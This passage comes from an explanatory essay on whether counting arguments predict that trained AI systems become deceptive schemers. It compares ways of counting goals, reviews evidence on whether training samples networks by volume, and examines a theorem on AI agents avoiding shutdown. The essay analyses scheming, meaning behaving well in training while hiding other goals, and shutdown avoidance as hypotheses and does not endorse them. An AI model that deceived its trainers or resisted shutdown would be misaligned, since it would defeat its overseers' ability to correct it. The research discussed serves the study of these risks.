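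He also asked what should replace the principle of indifference when one of 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and nobody has any clues. Belrose answered that a detective has a reason to count individual people, because convicting the wrong one is a serious harm, but that we have no comparable reason to divide up the space of goals in any particular way.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, disagrees with Belrose and Pope about what to count. He says a counting argument should count programs rather than functions, and should include the bits that make no difference. If we write programs as random strings of bits, a program that needs n bits takes up 2^(−n) of all strings, because every string that starts with those bits runs the same program. A short general rule for addition then has a far larger share than a long list of memorised answers, so counting predicts generalisation.

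Hubinger argues that the same count can favour deception. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify the intended goal, 15 bits to specify that the system has some long-term goal, and another 10 to specify which one. Each particular long-term goal then takes 25 bits, so it is less likely than the intended goal. But there are 2^10 = 1,024 of them, and any of them would suffice for deception. Their combined share is 2^(−15), 32 times that of the intended goal.

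These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the assumption that deception has only one acceptable alternative. Another participant pointed out that many goals closely related to reward might perform just as well without deception. If there were 64 such goals of 20 bits each, their combined share would be 2^(−14), twice that of the deceptive goals. Hubinger agreed that assuming a single alternative is a simplification.

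Belrose objected that Hubinger's measure is not indifferent, since it gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs. Belrose also argued that there is no reason to expect neural networks to resemble random computer programs. Hubinger considers the measure a reasonable first approximation, given that networks generalise. He would prefer to count a real network's parameter settings, but thinks nobody understands them well enough to do so.

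Steven Byrnes, who also took part in the discussion, disputes that simplicity and counting are separate considerations. "The goal is", followed by whatever is in memory, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", and it covers many more goals. He argues that nearly every goal is compatible with training for a system that already understands its situation and can plan, because giving the right answers is the best way to pursue it. He accepts that deception takes extra computation, which weighs against it. He also thinks that counting is negligible evidence if systems can't scheme in this way, and that the CoinRun agents were far from able to do so.

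### Three ways to count the same goals

A small example shows how much depends on the method of counting. Suppose an agent has trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It will later meet three new kinds of level, and in each it will either get the coin or go right. If each pattern of behavior counts as a goal, there are 2³ = 8 possible goals, all compatible with training.

Now suppose five on/off parameters control the agent. One determines whether it follows a single rule everywhere or a separate rule for each kind of level. Another sets the single rule, and the other three set the separate rules. Of the 32 settings, ten make the agent always get the coin, ten make it always go right, and two produce each of the six mixed patterns.

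Finally, suppose that in some language "go right" takes 1 bit to describe, "get the coin" takes 3 bits, and each mixed pattern takes 6. Halving a goal's weight for each bit in its description gives the shares in the last row.

| Method of counting | Always gets the coin | Always goes right | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Parameter settings | 31% | 31% | 37.5% |
| Description length | 17% | 70% | 13% |

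Most functions follow different rules in different situations, most parameter settings follow one rule everywhere, and most of the weight by description length is on going right. The last result would reverse in a language with a short word for "coin" and a long one for "right". These results can't be used to predict which goal training selects until someone shows that training resembles one of the three draws.

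Carlsmith runs into a similar problem when he estimates how much simpler a schemer's goal could be, because the importance of the difference depends on how training works. If a model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, 50 bits are enough to point to any of them. He allows one parameter per bit, so the simplest scheming goal saves at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion, which seems negligible. But if training weights goals by description length, as in Hubinger's calculation, a 50-bit difference makes the simpler goal about 10^15 times as likely as the other.

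Carlsmith also notes that if training strongly selected for simplicity, and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained entirely on gold coins should end up with that goal. He doubts this prediction, partly because it ignores the path training takes from one set of weights to the next.

### Does training sample networks by volume?

Researchers can compare trained networks with random ones that fit the same data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small batch of examples. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks on each of several two-way classification problems, stopping each network once it made no training errors. They then counted how often each function came up, treating two networks as the same function if they gave the same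 labels to a set of test cases.

They then estimated how often each function would come up if one drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data. If P(f) is the probability that a random network computes function f, and P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit, this is

P(f given a perfect fit) = P(f) / P(S).

The two sets of probabilities were closely correlated for several types of network and several versions of SGD. Among functions that fitted the training data, the probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a tiny fraction of functions with low error accounted for most of the probability in both sets. Drawing weights at random is therefore very different from drawing functions at random, because simple functions correspond to far more settings of the weights.

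These results contradict a uniform draw over functions, as Belrose and Pope argue, and support Hubinger's view that the count should be over something closer to parameters. But the comparison is indirect, because Mingard and colleagues estimated the random draws with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew random weights directly until they found a network that fitted all the training data, a method they call "guess-and-check". This is practical only with very few training examples. In that setting, the networks it found were about as accurate on new cases as those trained by SGD. The volume hypothesis is the idea that networks which generalise well take up most of the space of good fits.

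*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes conflicting results from later experiments. In 2024, Peleg and Hein found that guess-and-check networks did worse than SGD with up to 32 examples, and attributed the earlier result to the choice of initial weights and loss scaling. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used larger datasets and a method from physics, and found that typical well-fitting networks often did at least as well as SGD.

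Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied networks in which every weight is +1 or −1, so the settings are finite in number, though far too many to list. Their program walks randomly through the settings and becomes less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often. The correction needed to even out the visits shows how many settings have each combination.

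The table gives test accuracy in percent for their basic network. "Random" is the most common accuracy among settings that fit every training image, and "trained" is the average accuracy after gradient descent on the full training set.

| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: trained | Clothing: random | Clothing: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
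| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

For all three networks tested, the gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30. The researchers conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce and the network's structure matters more as data increase. The trend is less clear than this suggests, because with small batches the gap grew slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of six comparisons. For the digits in the table, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. For the clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

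A proof by Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, shows that a random draw can generalise without any help from the training method. They consider a network of width W and depth D and draw its weights uniformly, within fixed limits, from all those that fit n examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d explains the data, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new case is, with high probability, at most about

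wdWD / n,

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The small network can sit inside the large one in a huge number of ways, so networks that behave like it take up much more room than those that merely memorise. Doubling the width of the large network doubles the bound, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the volume around individual networks. They put the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves almost like Pythia 31M, a small language model, at one in 10^360,000,000. A poisoned image classifier had a smaller volume than a normally trained one, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Their method tends to underestimate volumes by an unknown amount. They think training probably doesn't sample networks exactly in proportion to volume, and favour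 a weaker version of the hypothesis in which this holds only between separate low-loss regions.

So volume predicts a trained network's accuracy much better than a count of functions does, but training still differs from a random draw. Some of the disagreement is also about what the term "counting argument" covers. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's post, one participant said that weighting networks by the distribution of their initial weights is not a counting argument, because it doesn't rely on indifference.

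### Why test accuracy does not settle the goal

All this evidence concerns new cases that resemble the training data. An agent that gets the coin and one that goes right are equally accurate on such cases, and so is a schemer that behaves well whenever it is in training. The failure of the memorisation argument therefore shows that training favours functions that continue the patterns in the data, but it does not show which of two goals training favours when both continue those patterns equally well.

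Belrose and Pope address this problem by discussing the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, which are usually the same thing in its environment. They reply that evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations those systems are likely to encounter. That is enough if training covers those situations, but the CoinRun agents' training did not.

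The strict counting argument fails under this objection because it requires a uniform draw over goals, and nobody has given a reason to expect one. The hazy version is still a reason to investigate scheming, though it can't supply a probability. Belrose and Pope estimate that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, but that doesn't follow from the failure of counting and needs direct evidence about the inductive bias of training. They offer some evidence of this kind. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But they only sketch this part of the case.

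Hubinger points to experiments in which language models kept reasoning deceptively throughout safety training. As a critic in the discussion noted, the researchers had deliberately trained those models to deceive in certain conditions. The experiments therefore test whether later training removes such behaviour, not whether ordinary training would select it.

### The uniform draw in the shutdown theorem

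Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about shutdown also relies on drawing goals uniformly, so that each goal that favours shutdown is no more likely than any of its n swapped versions that avoid shutdown. These goals assign rewards to states, so counting them is closer to counting functions, the kind of count that failed for addition, than to counting parameter settings.

The conclusion can survive some departure from uniformity. Suppose training is at most k times as likely to select a shutdown goal as any one of its swapped versions. If the rest of the proof holds, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is at least

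n/(n + k).

With four recurring states, the guarantee is 80% when k is 1 but only 20% when k is 16. With a million recurring states, k would have to be about a million to bring the guarantee down to 50%. If training weights goals by description length, a difference of 20 bits is enough to produce a bias that large. The probabilities that Mingard and colleagues estimated for different functions varied by far more than a factor of a million.

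The bias could also make avoiding shutdown even more likely than the theorem implies. An agent that has learned to value coins will probably value new states that contain coins, so the rewards it assigns to new states are not interchangeable. If the coins are in the recurring states, it has a reason to avoid shutdown. If its developers often rewarded it for stopping when asked, it may value shutdown itself. Predicting which will happen requires knowing how rewards generalise from training, which can't be inferred from the number of states.

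Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes a related criticism by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires bias an agent's choices in some ways, but that we should not give better than even odds to choices that promote its own survival. Clark argues, without counting goals, that if a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down early makes success less likely, whatever the distribution of goals. An agent with such a goal therefore has an incentive to avoid shutdown, but Clark accepts that an incentive of unknown strength is not a prediction. The argument also doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such an agent.
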